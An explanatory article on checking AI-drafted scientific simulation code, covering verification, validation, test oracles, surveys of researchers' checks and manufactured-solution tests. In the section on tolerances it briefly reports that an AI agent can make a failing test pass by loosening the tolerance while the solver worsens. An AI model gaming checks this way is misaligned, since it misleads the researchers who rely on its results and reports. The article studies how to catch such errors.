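# Checking scientific code written with AI assistants, and how its errors differ from those in human-written code

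## What it means for scientific code to be correct

A scientific simulation is a computer program that works out how a physical system behaves by solving the equations that describe it. Engineers simulate a bridge under load before anyone builds it, and cosmologists simulate the early universe because they cannot rerun it. Researchers increasingly ask generative AI assistants to draft these programs. The drafts often run, but Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) warn in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* that a program can finish without trouble and print believable numbers "while still implementing the wrong computation". Most of the terms used to distinguish such programs from correct ones are older than AI assistants.

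### From a metal rod to a number

An aluminium rod one metre long has both ends packed in ice. The temperature along it initially follows half a sine wave, from 0 °C at each end to 100 °C in the middle. How hot is the middle 1,000 seconds later?

The physics comes first. The standard model is the heat equation,

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the temperature at position x and time t, and α, the thermal diffusivity, measures how fast heat spreads through the metal (about 0.0001 square metres per second for aluminium). The equation ignores heat that leaks through the sides of the rod into the air. For a well-wrapped rod that is fine. For a bare one in a cold room it is a mistake, and a flawless program would reproduce it. The starting temperatures (the initial conditions), the ice at the ends (the boundary conditions) and the value of α are further chances to go wrong. ASME's *Introduction to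 VVUQ* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, marks the input data and the mathematical model as the places where modelling assumptions come in.

A computer cannot store the temperature at every point of a rod, so the next step is to discretise: to replace the rod with a row of points, say 10 cm apart, and time with short steps, say 50 seconds each. The heat equation becomes a rule for updating each point from its neighbours,

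new uᵢ = uᵢ + r (uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁), with r = α Δt / Δx²

where Δt is the time step and Δx the spacing. Whoever derives the rule can drop a term or a factor on the way. A rod is a forgiving case. In the finite element method, a standard way to simulate solids, the analyst rewrites the governing equations in integral form, cuts the body into small elements, computes each element's contribution and assembles them all into one large system of equations. Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues (2026), in *FEM-Bench*, a set of coding tasks built on this method, note that a failure can come from the governing equations, from the conversion between an element's coordinates and the whole body's, or from arithmetic that is sensitive to rounding.

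A person or an AI assistant then turns the rule into code, and this step can introduce mistakes. If a loop stops one point short, part of the rod never changes from its starting temperature. If the code takes the spacing in centimetres and the diffusivity in square metres per second, r is 10,000 times too small and the rod hardly cools at all.

Even a correct program needs the right settings. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific software, reports cases in which settings switched off part of a flow simulation without stopping it. In three runs, the agent wrote a block of settings under a name that the solver never reads. Elsewhere, a value of zero kept the pressure gradient that drives the flow at zero.

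These are silent errors, which give a wrong result without a crash or a warning. The rod with mixed-up units is another example. Its plot is a smooth arch, and a reader who doesn't know how fast aluminium cools would accept it. Familiar tests can miss silent errors too. *Aether.jl* (Ho, 2026) describes a code for astrophysical fluids that AI agents wrote under Ho's direction. In one session an agent added a published method for flows much slower than sound but left out a pressure term. The omission cancelled the correction that the method exists to make. The code still passed the standard tests with shock waves, and finding the omission took a line-by-line comparison with the algebra in the original paper.

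### Solving the equations right, and solving the right equations

Verification is checking that a program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve. The temperature at the middle of the rod has an exact solution, 100 e^(−π²αt/L²), where L is the rod's length. After 1,000 seconds this gives 37.27 °C, and the program's output should match it. The version with mixed-up units fails this check because its output is still almost 100 °C.

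Validation is checking that the equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose. For the rod, this requires measuring its temperature with a thermometer. If the thermometer reads 31 °C because the sides leak heat, the model fails validation even if the program passed verification. The measurements must also suit the model's purpose. In ASME's example, planners should compare a traffic model with rush-hour data, not data from a quiet Sunday morning. *Verification and Validation*, from NAFEMS, an association of engineers who use simulation, reduces verification and validation to two questions: "did we solve the equations right?" and "did we solve the right equations?"

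Confusing verification with validation wastes time. Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies and found that scientists tend to see the code and the model as one thing, so they test the code to judge the model. They cite scientists who believed they needed new physics or a new algorithm and later found a small fault in the code. A mismatch with experiment cannot show by itself whether the code or the model is wrong, which is a good reason to do verification first. The terms are also used inconsistently. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, uses "validation" for making sure that lines of code are accurate, but much of that work is verification in ASME's terms.

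ASME further divides verification into code verification and solution verification. Code verification checks the program for bugs by running it on a problem with a known answer. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular run whose exact answer is not known.

All of this requires a specification, a statement of what the program should compute, including its equations, boundary and initial conditions, coefficients, units and outputs. The rod's specification would fit in a few lines: the heat equation, ends at 0 °C, a half-sine starting temperature, α of 0.0001, lengths in metres, and the temperature at the middle after 1,000 seconds as the output. A researcher who types "simulate heat flow in an aluminium rod" gives the assistant much less detail, so it has to guess the rest. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory defines correctness as behaving according to a mathematical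 specification, so by its definition code written without one is neither correct nor incorrect.

The specification for numerical code also needs an accuracy requirement, because the output will almost never be exact. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) examines a public competition for fast code that splits a matrix into two simpler ones, a common step in solving systems of equations. The organisers limited how far the product of the two factors could differ from the original matrix, and allowed a larger difference for larger matrices. With such a limit, people can settle a dispute over whether an answer is accurate enough by calculating its error.

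### When nobody knows the answer

37.27 °C is a reference result, an answer that people trust independently of the code under test. Reference results also come from published values and established programs. ASME's list includes classical formulas, highly accurate numerical solutions and manufactured solutions, for which the tester picks the answer first and works back to a problem that has it. A test oracle is whatever decides whether a test's output is right. A line of code that accepts any temperature within 0.7 degrees of 37.27 is an oracle, and so is a supervisor who looks at a plot and judges whether it is right.

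A formula gives the temperature of the ice-bound rod, but people write simulations mostly for problems that have no formula, often because no one has any other way to get the answer. Without a known answer to check the output against, they face what software testers call the oracle problem. About 30 percent of the studies that Kanewala and Bieman reviewed report this problem, and a missing formula is not its only cause. Some models are uncertain enough that no single output is right, and exploratory work often starts without firm requirements from which to derive an expected output. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) describes the same problem among scientists who now receive their code from an AI tool. They often explore data or simulate systems that they cannot observe directly, so they "do not already know what the correct result should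 look like".

Scientists often rely on substitutes for a known correct answer, and each has limits. A simplified case with an obvious answer may never run the part of the code that overflows or loses precision. If a second program, written independently to the same specification, disagrees with the first, either could be wrong. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, since independently written programs produced the same failures in an experiment cited by Kanewala and Bieman. A mismatch with measurements could come from errors in the code or in the model. Expert judgement can miss a fault that changes the output only slightly.

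Another approach, metamorphic testing, needs no known answer because it checks a relation between runs. For example, doubling every starting temperature of the rod should double every later temperature. This check is easy to run, but a program with the wrong diffusivity still passes it.

Kanewala and Bieman found no empirical study that had measured how well the traditional substitutes work against subtle faults. Their search ended in January 2013, so later work may have narrowed the gap. *Methodology for development of scientific software and test frameworks* (2022), which draws on software for physics experiments, grades code by its trustworthiness instead of judging it right or wrong. This grading still requires something reliable to compare with, and the paper suggests, among other things, comparing intermediate steps of a calculation, some of which have a meaningful benchmark.

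### Why a correct program gives a slightly wrong answer

If a programmer codes the rod's update rule without any mistake, using points 10 cm apart and steps of 50 seconds, the program calculates a temperature of 36.65 °C at the middle after 1,000 seconds. The exact answer is 37.27 °C. The difference of 0.62 degrees is discretisation error, which is expected when a finite grid or time step is used to approximate the exact solution. Halving the spacing to 5 cm and quartering the time step reduces the error to 0.15 degrees. Rounding adds a little more error, since computers keep a limited number of digits.

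Now suppose that another programmer copies the diffusivity from the wrong line of a table and gets 0.0000985, which is 1.5 percent too low. The wrong coefficient makes the rod cool too slowly, while the coarse grid makes it cool too fast. The two nearly cancel:

| Spacing between points | Correct program | Program with the wrong diffusivity | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 36.65 °C | 37.22 °C | 37.27 °C |
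| 5 cm | 37.12 °C | 37.68 °C | 37.27 °C |

On the coarse grid, the program with the bug is closer to the correct answer. A test with a tolerance of 0.7 degrees would pass both programs, and one with a tolerance of 0.1 degrees would pass the faulty program and reject the correct one. The bug shows only on the finer grid, where the correct program becomes more accurate and the faulty one becomes less accurate. Verification therefore relies heavily on the rate at which the error shrinks as the grid gets finer, called the observed order of accuracy.

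The rod is a simple example, but the effect is general. Kanewala and Bieman list rounding, truncation and model simplifications among the things that can hide faults in real scientific code. Hamdi and colleagues accordingly ask that verification use tolerances suited to each quantity to separate acceptable numerical discrepancies from implementation errors.

Choosing the tolerance is therefore part of the test. In one experiment in Kanewala and Bieman's review, a tighter tolerance caught more faults. Another team had some success with breaking an algorithm into small steps and testing each one, which limits the buildup of numerical error. Ho notes that an agent can make a failing test pass by loosening the tolerance while the solver itself gets worse, so in the Aether.jl project a person approved every tolerance.

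### Kinds of test

A unit test runs one small piece of a program by itself, such as the update rule for a single point of the rod. A system test runs the whole simulation and checks the output. A regression test reruns old cases after a change to the code and flags any difference from the earlier results.

Different kinds of tests catch different faults. Kanewala and Bieman's review describes a team of climate modellers whose unit tests found two faults that system tests could not reveal. Regression tests compare new output with earlier output, which may itself have been wrong. When an improvement to the code changes its output, the test fails, and the developers have to store new expected outputs. *Definition and Categorization of Tests for CSE Software*, a Better Scientific Software guide for people who write computational science code, observes that developers often do this without verifying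 the new outputs enough.

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. In the competition that Fountoulakis and colleagues examined, the five top-ranked entries had passed all of the competition's accuracy tests, and at least one of their developers had worked with AI coding agents. The researchers then ran 1,050 more test cases, drawn from the competition's own generator and judged by its own checker. All five entries failed at least one case. The fourth-ranked entry failed 3 and the fifth-ranked failed 357, while the standard library routine that served as the competition's baseline passed them all. A mathematical proof that code meets its specification would cover every input. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is working towards such proofs for widely used solver libraries, but the project began only in 2025 and will take four years.

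### Completion, chat and agents

"AI assistant" covers tools that leave very different amounts of work to the researcher. Code completion suggests the next few lines in the editor as a person types. A chat assistant writes a function or script in response to a plain-language request, and the researcher usually runs it and reports any problems back to it. An agent is an AI model that can run code, read the results and revise its work over many steps, so it can write a program and fix its failures before anyone looks at it.

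By 2026, agents could write whole solvers. In the post *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (2026), Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes having the model Claude Opus 4.6 write a program that predicts the statistics of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The agent worked for a few days with occasional steering, and its program's main outputs came within one percent of those of CLASS, an established program for the same job. The program did not match CLASS acceptably everywhere, and for a while the agent tested its code at only one setting of the cosmological parameters. Mishra-Sharma does not specialise in such solvers, and according to the post, expert groups had typically spent months to years on comparable ones with fewer features.

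Ho went further with Aether.jl, a production code for magnetised gas and dust, which took about two months and 60 logged working sessions in the summer of 2026. It has run on 32,768 graphics processors at once. Ho accepted the agent's work without correction in 20 of the sessions. A person had to step in during the other 40, and in 12 of those the main problem was the physics or the numerical method.

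Checking code has not sped up as much as writing it. Fountoulakis and colleagues write that agents now produce numerical software far faster than an expert can review it. Barnes, an astronomer, estimates that generating thousands of working lines takes minutes, while becoming convinced that they are right takes days or weeks.

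## How researchers check AI-drafted code

Researchers mostly check AI-drafted code by running it and looking at the output. The fullest evidence is a survey from July and August 2025 that O'Brien and colleagues analysed a year later. Each respondent described one recent research task for which they had used an AI tool, including their goal, how they used the tool and how they decided whether its output was acceptable. They also rated from 1 to 5 their confidence that they could do the task without AI, that the tool could do it, and that they could judge the result.

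The survey drew 1,272 responses. Of these, 868 were complete and came from researchers who program, and 527 of those described a task done with AI. Nearly all of these respondents worked in the United States, most of them at universities, and two in five were student research assistants. The median respondent had been programming for six years. Respondents came from mailing lists and online communities for scientific programming, so the sample probably overrepresents people interested in programming. If anything, that should make the reported checks look better than average practice.

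To count the checks, the researchers sorted the accounts into categories, which the lead author drafted from 106 randomly chosen accounts. All three researchers then separately categorised two batches of 25 accounts, meeting after each batch to settle disagreements. Their agreement reached 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. By the usual rule of thumb, that is good enough for tentative conclusions. The lead author sorted most of the rest alone. Twenty-one accounts were too vague to categorise, which left 506.

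The researchers counted a check only if the respondent mentioned it, so someone who wrote about looking at a plot was not counted as having run the code that drew it. They counted "I tested it" as running the code, unless the account clearly described a test suite, a set of tests that a programmer can rerun after each change. An account could mention several checks, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

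| Check mentioned | Accounts (of 506) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output (other than plots) | 114 | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 82 | 16.2% |
| Used knowledge of the field or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation, published work or other code | 45 | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known result | 38 | 7.5% |
| Ran a test suite | 14 | 2.8% |
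| Asked the AI tool to explain its code | 14 | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 10 | 2.0% |
| Worked through the mathematics by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Asked a second AI tool | 2 | 0.4% |

Running a program reveals crashes, but not silent errors such as the rod's mixed-up units. Comparing the output with a known result would expose that mistake at once, but only 38 accounts mention any such comparison.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest sorting checks by whether they bring in anything from outside the exchange between the person and the AI tool. Running the code, looking at its output and asking the same tool for an explanation stay inside that exchange. A hand calculation, an existing program or a colleague's opinion adds evidence that the tool did not produce. The accounts that mention outside references, known results, colleagues or hand calculation add up to 99, so at most a fifth of the 506 describe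 a check of this kind. Test suites are hard to classify because their independence depends on who wrote the tests.

### Plots, data and simulations

Most of the accounts have little to do with simulation. The largest groups concern preparing data (121 accounts), making plots (100) and fixing errors in code (88). Only 59 concern mathematical or scientific computing, the category that includes simulations and equation solvers.

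The right check depends on the task. Someone who asks ChatGPT to change the colours in a bar chart can see whether it worked, and one respondent called such a plot "literally visually validated". O'Brien and colleagues think that looking may be the right check there. Mistakes in data preparation often don't show in the output. If a program drops some rows while merging two tables, for example, the merged table can still look normal. To catch such mistakes, one respondent made two small files for which the answer was easy to work out and ran the generated code on those first.

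Researchers checked debugging least thoroughly. In 31 of the 88 accounts, running the code was the only check, usually to see whether the error message had gone away. A fix can clear an error message by repairing a misplaced bracket or by skipping the calculation that caused the error. Skipping a calculation can change a scientific result, but the accounts are not detailed enough to show which kind of fix was made.

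People who used AI for scientific computing described more than one check in 34 of 59 accounts (58 percent), compared with 44 percent of accounts overall. Only seven relied solely on running the code. Some compared the output with published results, textbook examples or an earlier version of their own program. One checked a few electrical current balances by hand to see whether the output was physically possible. Another had the tool write a function whose mathematics they did not fully understand, and judged it only by whether it returned the expected results on a set of test inputs.

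These numbers are encouraging for simulation, but they are small and come from a category that includes tasks as different as a control system, a single integral and a plasma model.

### One task is not a habit

When the same 506 people described their general programming habits, 28.7 percent said they regularly use unit tests, and 33.6 percent said they regularly use code review, in which another person reads the code. By comparison, 2.8 percent of the accounts mention a test suite and 2.0 percent mention a colleague. The difference might suggest that researchers drop their standards when AI writes the code.

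The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the two sets of figures measure different things. The questions about habits covered a person's programming in general and named each practice. The written accounts covered a single task, and respondents had to remember their checks without a list. A researcher who tests a shared software package every week, but most recently used ChatGPT to recolour a chart, would count toward the 28.7 percent but not the 2.8 percent, and may have acted sensibly both times.

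The rule for sorting the answer "I tested it" also makes the lower figure smaller, since some people who gave that answer may have run real tests. O'Brien and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds on what people did, though they add that some respondents may have exaggerated how careful they were. To find out whether researchers test AI-drafted code less than their own, a study would need to compare similar tasks done with each kind of code.

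### Confidence does not track checking

O'Brien and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many kinds of check respondents described and how confident they were in their ability to judge the output. Which of the five most common checks they had used did not predict their confidence either.

Confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and confidence in doing the task unaided (0.30) were better predictors of how sure people were of their judgement. Both correlations are modest, each accounting for about a tenth of the variation between people, but confidence in the tool was a better predictor than anything people reported doing to check its work.

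There are at least two possible explanations. People may have run checks that they did not write down, which would hide a real link, or trust may partly replace checking. A 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, whose format O'Brien and colleagues used for their own survey, found that people with more confidence in generative AI scrutinised its output less. O'Brien and colleagues do not choose between the two explanations.

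The researchers also compared confidence only across the five most common checks, because the others were too rare to analyse separately. Those five did not include comparison with a known result or test suites, which are stronger checks and matter most for simulation code. The survey therefore doesn't show whether people who used either of these were more confident, or whether their confidence was justified.

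Programming experience made no detectable difference to the checks people reported, but it did affect whether they trusted the tool or themselves more. Those with less than about four years of experience tended to rate the tool above themselves, and those with more tended to do the reverse. This makes it hard for the less experienced group to overrule the tool.

### What gets past people

In an earlier study, *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) surveyed 199 researchers at a large public university in May 2024, interviewed 14 and examined records of their exchanges with AI tools. Unlike survey answers, these records don't depend on what people remember doing.

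The interviewees mostly programmed in several languages and libraries, some of which they knew only slightly, and they used the tools in place of documentation. They checked the code much as the later respondents did, by running it and looking at the output. Some of their checks were circular, because they accepted the tool's explanation of its own code without consulting another source.

The interviewees were typically confident that they could catch errors, but the logs contained several cases in which the tool had introduced behaviour that the user did not intend and that could affect a scientific result. O'Brien concludes that some researchers' checks may be poorly suited to AI-drafted code, especially when it is hard to see from the output whether a calculation is right. Several cases among 14 people do not establish an error rate, and interviewees at one university cannot represent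 all scientists. But the logs are better evidence than researchers' memories of how carefully they checked, and they suggest overconfidence.

Two studies that O'Brien cites disagree about how well looking at the output works. Gu and colleagues watched professional analysts verify AI-generated analyses and reported that quick looks at properties such as a table's shape and column names were successful. Ragavan and colleagues, who studied people using plain language to do spreadsheet calculations, saw one participant accept a table of summary statistics because it had the right shape, although its numbers were wrong. Shape is a reasonable test of whether a program did the right kind of thing, but it doesn't show whether the numbers are right, so it is not enough for checking a simulation, whose results are numbers.

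In February 2026, the astrophysicist Paul Sutter presented to collaborators a new version of his algorithm for finding voids, the nearly empty regions between galaxies. He had written it with extensive help from an AI tool, and it ran ten times faster than the old version and could handle surveys a hundred times larger. About ten minutes into the talk, a collaborator said that something seemed off. The program was handling the edges of the surveys wrongly. "It was subtle, but it was very wrong," Sutter wrote in the magazine *Nautilus*, and so was everything that depended on it (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work*).

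This kind of mistake can easily occur at the edges of a galaxy survey. A survey covers only part of the sky, and a program that ignores where the data stop can treat missing data as a lack of galaxies. The old version was an obvious comparison, but the new one was supposed to handle messy real data better, so some disagreement was expected and a difference near the edges might not have looked like a fault.

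One anecdote cannot show that AI tools make such mistakes more often than people do, and astronomers made mistakes at survey edges long before they had AI tools. Sutter is an expert on voids and had worked on the code at length, but the person who caught the mistake had only listened to a talk. That person had no stake in the program and brought fresh expectations.

### Reading the code

About a fifth of the accounts in the 2025 survey mention reading the code, which can catch errors even when the output looks right. Some respondents went line by line. Several had a personal rule against pasting generated code into their programs and instead retyped or adapted it, which forced them to look at every line.

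When reading code, a missing line is harder to notice than a wrong one, as with the pressure term absent from Ho's fluid code. Reading therefore works best with the specification or source equations open beside the code. The reader must also be able to follow the code, but researchers often turn to AI tools when they are working in a language they don't know well. A study by Zi and colleagues, cited by O'Brien and colleagues, found that beginners struggle to understand generated code even when it is correct.

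Long programs are also harder to check, because careful reading takes more time and is more tempting to skip. One respondent admitted to reading less, and relying more on just running the code, as a program grew longer and more complicated. Chat tools make this worse when they rewrite a long block in reply to a small request, because the user has to reread all of it to find out what changed.

AI tools can also help a reader find errors in code. One respondent, reviewing a paper with about 2,000 lines of accompanying code, described an error in the paper to ChatGPT, gave it the code, and immediately got the exact location of the mistake. But the reviewer already knew that there was a mistake and how it affected the results. Asking a tool to check 2,000 lines for any error at all is a much more open-ended task.

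A colleague can judge the overall approach as well as the individual lines of code, as Sutter's collaborator did. But only ten accounts mention asking a colleague, and these requests seem to have been informal favours, such as checking with a professor or asking someone in the lab to try the code.

### What published guidance recommends

The journal *PLOS Computational Biology* published several sets of rules for AI-assisted work in 2026. Of these, *Twelve quick tips for AI-assisted coding in science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) covers checking in the most detail. It advises researchers to start well before any code exists, by learning enough about the data and the conventions of the field to recognise a wrong answer. It also recommends writing down the inputs, the expected outputs, the edge cases and the criteria for success, which together make up most of a specification.

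Researchers should write their own tests before asking for code wherever possible, so that the AI has to meet their criteria. They should read any tests the AI writes, since some pass without checking the logic. After finding a bug, they should have the AI write a test that catches it, in case it returns. They should also watch an agent as it works and be ready to stop it and start again, because it can continue confidently in the wrong direction.

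*Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development* (King, Abowd and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its advice to environmental scientists with a real project, an index of how well communities and landscapes can withstand wildfire. The six-person team plotted distributions and maps at every stage to catch oddities before they spread to later steps, and tested how the code handled missing data. They had one AI model criticise the logic of code that another had drafted, and team members reviewed one another's work. The AI review caught some problems, including values written directly into the code that should have been adjustable. A scientist with more than ten years of professional experience took responsibility for every major decision.

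Auslander (2026), in *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, explains that such rules matter in computational biology because AI tools let laboratory biologists and clinicians with little computational training use advanced methods. The results may look reasonable but be wrong, and still inform clinical decisions. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) predicts that research communities will come to expect papers to name the AI systems used, disclose how the researchers prompted them and describe in the methods section how they validated the code. These disclosures would help readers, who otherwise cannot tell whether researchers compared their AI-drafted code with a known solution or only ran it.

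Practice in 2025 was a long way from this advice:

| Recommended practice | What the 2025 accounts mention |
|---|---|
| Write tests before asking for code | 2.8% mention any test suite, written before or after |
| Use AI to extend the tests of existing code | 1.8% used AI for checks of this sort |
| Have other people review the work | 2.0% asked a colleague |
| Have a second AI model criticise the code | 0.4% |
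| Read the generated code | 19.4% |

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Bridgeford and colleagues address people whose software will be used more than once. They explicitly exclude one-off scripts, which presumably account for many of the tasks in the survey. Changing a font, for example, doesn't require a test suite. But all of the advice applies to a simulation that will support a published result, and the 59 scientific-computing accounts suggest that some researchers already follow parts of it.

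There is also little evidence that the advice works. Bridgeford and colleagues base their tips on their experience with the tools, and King and colleagues developed theirs in group discussions. Neither team measured whether researchers who follow the rules make fewer mistakes. Much of the advice predates AI and is well argued, but that does not show how many errors each practice would catch in AI-drafted code. The wildfire project had no comparison group.

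Scientists have neglected formal testing for decades, partly because it takes time. Bridgeford and colleagues are optimistic that AI will change this, since it can write much of the tedious part of a test suite. O'Brien and colleagues are less convinced that conventional testing is what scientists need. They propose that AI tools produce a check alongside the code, such as a tiny dataset that a person can inspect by eye for a data task, or a comparison with a known quantity or limiting case for a simulation. They also suggest teaching students which features of an output experienced scientists examine, since much of that knowledge is never written down. The two proposals are fairly compatible, because a limiting case that a tool runs once can be added to a test suite and run every time.

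### From chat to agents

The 2025 survey mostly describes people using chatbots. ChatGPT was the main tool for 61.7 percent of respondents. Only 15 of the 506 named Cursor or Claude Code, two tools that can work as agents. O'Brien and colleagues say their findings describe a period that has already passed.

Newer surveys cover how many people use AI more than how they check its output. Besser, Jensen and Katz (2026) surveyed faculty and staff who develop or maintain research software at one American university, and about a third reported using generative AI. Van Tuyl surveyed research software engineers, who build such software for a living, and found that roughly four in five used AI tools at work. Adoption therefore seems to depend heavily on the group surveyed. The written answers in both surveys are mostly about uses such as drafting code, debugging and working with undocumented functions.

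A chatbot user sees at least some of the output, but an agent may produce thousands of lines of code along with a report that everything passes. The agent has by then already run the code to see whether it works, which was the most common check in the survey, and running it again adds almost nothing. The researcher's job shifts from thinking of checks to judging whether the agent's checks were any good, and O'Brien and colleagues expect this to become a larger part of scientific programming. They think that studying it will require watching scientists at work, because many of the checks that matter happen in a scientist's head and aren't recorded in the code or the chat log.

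## Checking against problems with known answers

Few researchers in the 2025 survey mentioned comparing their output with a known result. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, ranks four ways of judging a code. The weakest is to have an expert look at the output. The second is to measure the difference from an exact solution and decide whether it is small enough. The third is to check that this difference shrinks as the grid gets finer, and the strictest is to check that it shrinks at the rate theory predicts for the method. Roy recommends the strictest test because it is the hardest to pass, and so the most sensitive to coding mistakes.

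### Exact solutions

Comparing a program with an exact formula, such as the one that gives 37.27 °C for the cooling rod, exposes any mistake that changes the answer by more than the tolerance. But problems with exact solutions tend to be simple, so the comparison can miss mistakes in parts of the program that the test problem doesn't use.

Roy's example is Couette flow, in which a fluid fills the gap between two parallel plates and one plate slides. The fluid's speed rises in a straight line from the still plate to the moving one. In the equations, viscosity multiplies the second derivative of the speed, which is zero for a straight line. A program with the wrong factor in its viscosity term would therefore still match the exact solution.

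Plasma physicists have the same problem. The developers of BOUT++, a toolkit for simulating plasmas, regularly run tests with exact solutions, but *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016) explains that such solutions exist only for simple shapes such as slabs and cylinders, and usually only for simplified equations.

### Refining the grid

On a fine enough grid, discretisation error follows a simple rule, E ≈ C hᵖ. Here h is the spacing between points, C is a constant that depends on the problem, and p is the order of accuracy. Halving the spacing divides the error by 2ᵖ, so two runs are enough to measure p:

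p = log₂(E_h / E_{h/2})

The theory of each method predicts a value, its formal order, and the tester checks whether the observed order matches.

Suppose an electric current heats a rod from inside until its temperature stops changing. With the rod's length and conductivity both set to 1, the temperature u satisfies −u″ = f, where f is the heat supplied at each point. The standard three-point scheme replaces this with

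(2uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁ − uᵢ₊₁) / h² = fᵢ

For the temperature to be u = sin(πx), the heat supplied must be f = π² sin(πx). A correct program given this f has a relative error of about 0.0083 at h = 0.1 and 0.0021 at h = 0.05. Halving h divides the error by about four, so p is about 2, the formal order of the scheme.

The convergence rate is more informative than the size of the errors. If a mistake added 0.005 to both errors, they would be 0.0133 and 0.0071, which still look small, but p would drop to about 0.9.

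A low observed order can have causes other than a bug, and Roy lists non-smooth solutions, flawed algorithms, and grids too coarse for the rule to apply. Rounding and stopping an iterative solver early can also distort the result, and Roy wants both errors to be at least 100 times smaller than the discretisation error. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, ran an established finite element package on a problem with a sharp-edged electrode and observed an order of only 1.09. More accurate elements, on a mesh refined to a nanometre at the electrode's corners, raised it to 4.8.

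The tester also has to know which method the code is supposed to use. *PDE-SHARP* (2025), a system in which language models write and refine equation solvers, measured the order of its generated programs in this way, and most reached only first order. That result is expected if the intended method is first-order, but it may point to an error if the intended method is second-order.

When there is no exact solution, testers can compare three grids with one another:

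p = log₂((u_h − u_{h/2}) / (u_{h/2} − u_{h/4}))

This check, self-convergence, shows that the program is settling on some answer at the expected rate, but any program that accurately solves the wrong equation will also pass. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) used both self-convergence and manufactured solutions on its solvers, because manufactured solutions reveal sign errors and wrongly weighted neighbours that self-convergence misses.

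### Manufactured solutions

The method of manufactured solutions lets testers check a program even when its equations have no known exact solution. The tester chooses a solution, substitutes it into the equations, and works out the source term that would produce it. The program then solves the equations with that source term on several grids, and the tester compares the results with the chosen solution. This solution doesn't have to be physically realistic, because verification concerns only the mathematics.

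If the conductivity k of the same heated rod rises along its length, so that k = 1 + x, the equation becomes −(k u′)′ = f. The tester chooses u = x(1 − x), which is zero at both ends. Then u′ = 1 − 2x, so k u′ = 1 − x − 2x², and the source must be f = 1 + 4x.

By the product rule, −(k u′)′ equals −k u″ − k′u′. Suppose that an AI assistant leaves out the k′u′ term, so that its program solves −k u″ = f. Its answers a quarter of the way along the rod are as follows:

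| Grid spacing | Correct program | Program without k′u′ | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.18750 | 0.17321 | 0.18750 |
| 1/8 | 0.18750 | 0.17236 | 0.18750 |
| 1/16 | 0.18750 | 0.17214 | 0.18750 |

The faulty program produces a smooth arch that is zero at both ends and looks correct. In the middle of the rod it gives about 0.2452 instead of 0.25, an error of 2 percent, so a test that checked only that point with a 5 percent tolerance would miss the fault. At x = 0.25 it settles at about 0.172 instead of 0.1875, which is 8 percent too low. Refining the grid makes the error slightly larger, and the observed order of convergence against the exact solution is about zero.

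A self-convergence test, however, misses the mistake. With the three faulty values, the three-grid formula gives p of about 2, the correct order for this scheme. A test with constant conductivity also misses it, because k′ is then zero and so is the missing term. The faulty program therefore passes the sin(πx) test above.

The correct program matches the exact solution on every grid because the scheme makes no discretisation error on a quadratic. That makes the mistake easy to spot, but it leaves no error for measuring the order of accuracy. Roy advises choosing functions whose derivatives do not vanish, such as sines and exponentials. With u = sin(πx) the source becomes π²(1 + x) sin(πx) − π cos(πx), and a tester can check both the term and the order. Roy also advises keeping the terms of the equation similar in size, so that a large one does not hide a mistake in a small one.

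The algebra gets long for real equations, so Roy recommends software that does it symbolically and outputs the source term as code. Roy and colleagues tested two programs for supersonic flow on five grids, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points, and both reached second-order accuracy. AI agents can now do much of this work. The 2026 review *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* describes one that writes the symbolic code for a manufactured solution and its source term, then runs the convergence study.

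According to *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. The report's blind tests show that it doesn't catch some other kinds. Roy points out that it generally misses mistakes that only make a program slow or fragile. Each option that changes the equations needs its own source term and stays unverified until someone tests it. Shock waves are a bigger gap because the method relies on smooth solutions. When Roy wrote, how to handle solutions that aren't smooth was still an open research question.

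The source term can also be wrong. If the tester or the assistant mistakenly derives it from −k u″, the result is f = 2 + 2x, and the faulty program reproduces x(1 − x) exactly, so the derivation has to start from the specification, not from the code.

Even a perfect result on a problem with a known answer applies only to the solver. The researcher's own run has different inputs, and someone can still enter the wrong conductivity or set the wrong end of the rod as insulated.

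### Conservation, symmetry and limiting cases

Some checks need no exact solution because they test for a property that any correct answer must have. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues list several from solid mechanics. In a patch test, a small group of elements must reproduce a uniform stretch exactly. In an equilibrium check, the forces must balance. Other checks test for symmetry and whether the energy adds up. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues think such tests are especially valuable for AI-written code because a failure can be traced to its cause, such as faulty logic, geometry or arithmetic.

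How much these checks catch depends on the mistake. The program without the k′u′ term does well on most of them:

| Check | Program without k′u′ |
|---|---|
| The temperature is above zero everywhere inside the rod | Passes |
| Doubling the heat supplied doubles the temperature | Passes |
| Turning the rod end to end turns the curve end to end | Passes |
| With constant conductivity, the answer matches the textbook | Passes |
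| The heat leaving both ends equals the heat supplied | Passes |
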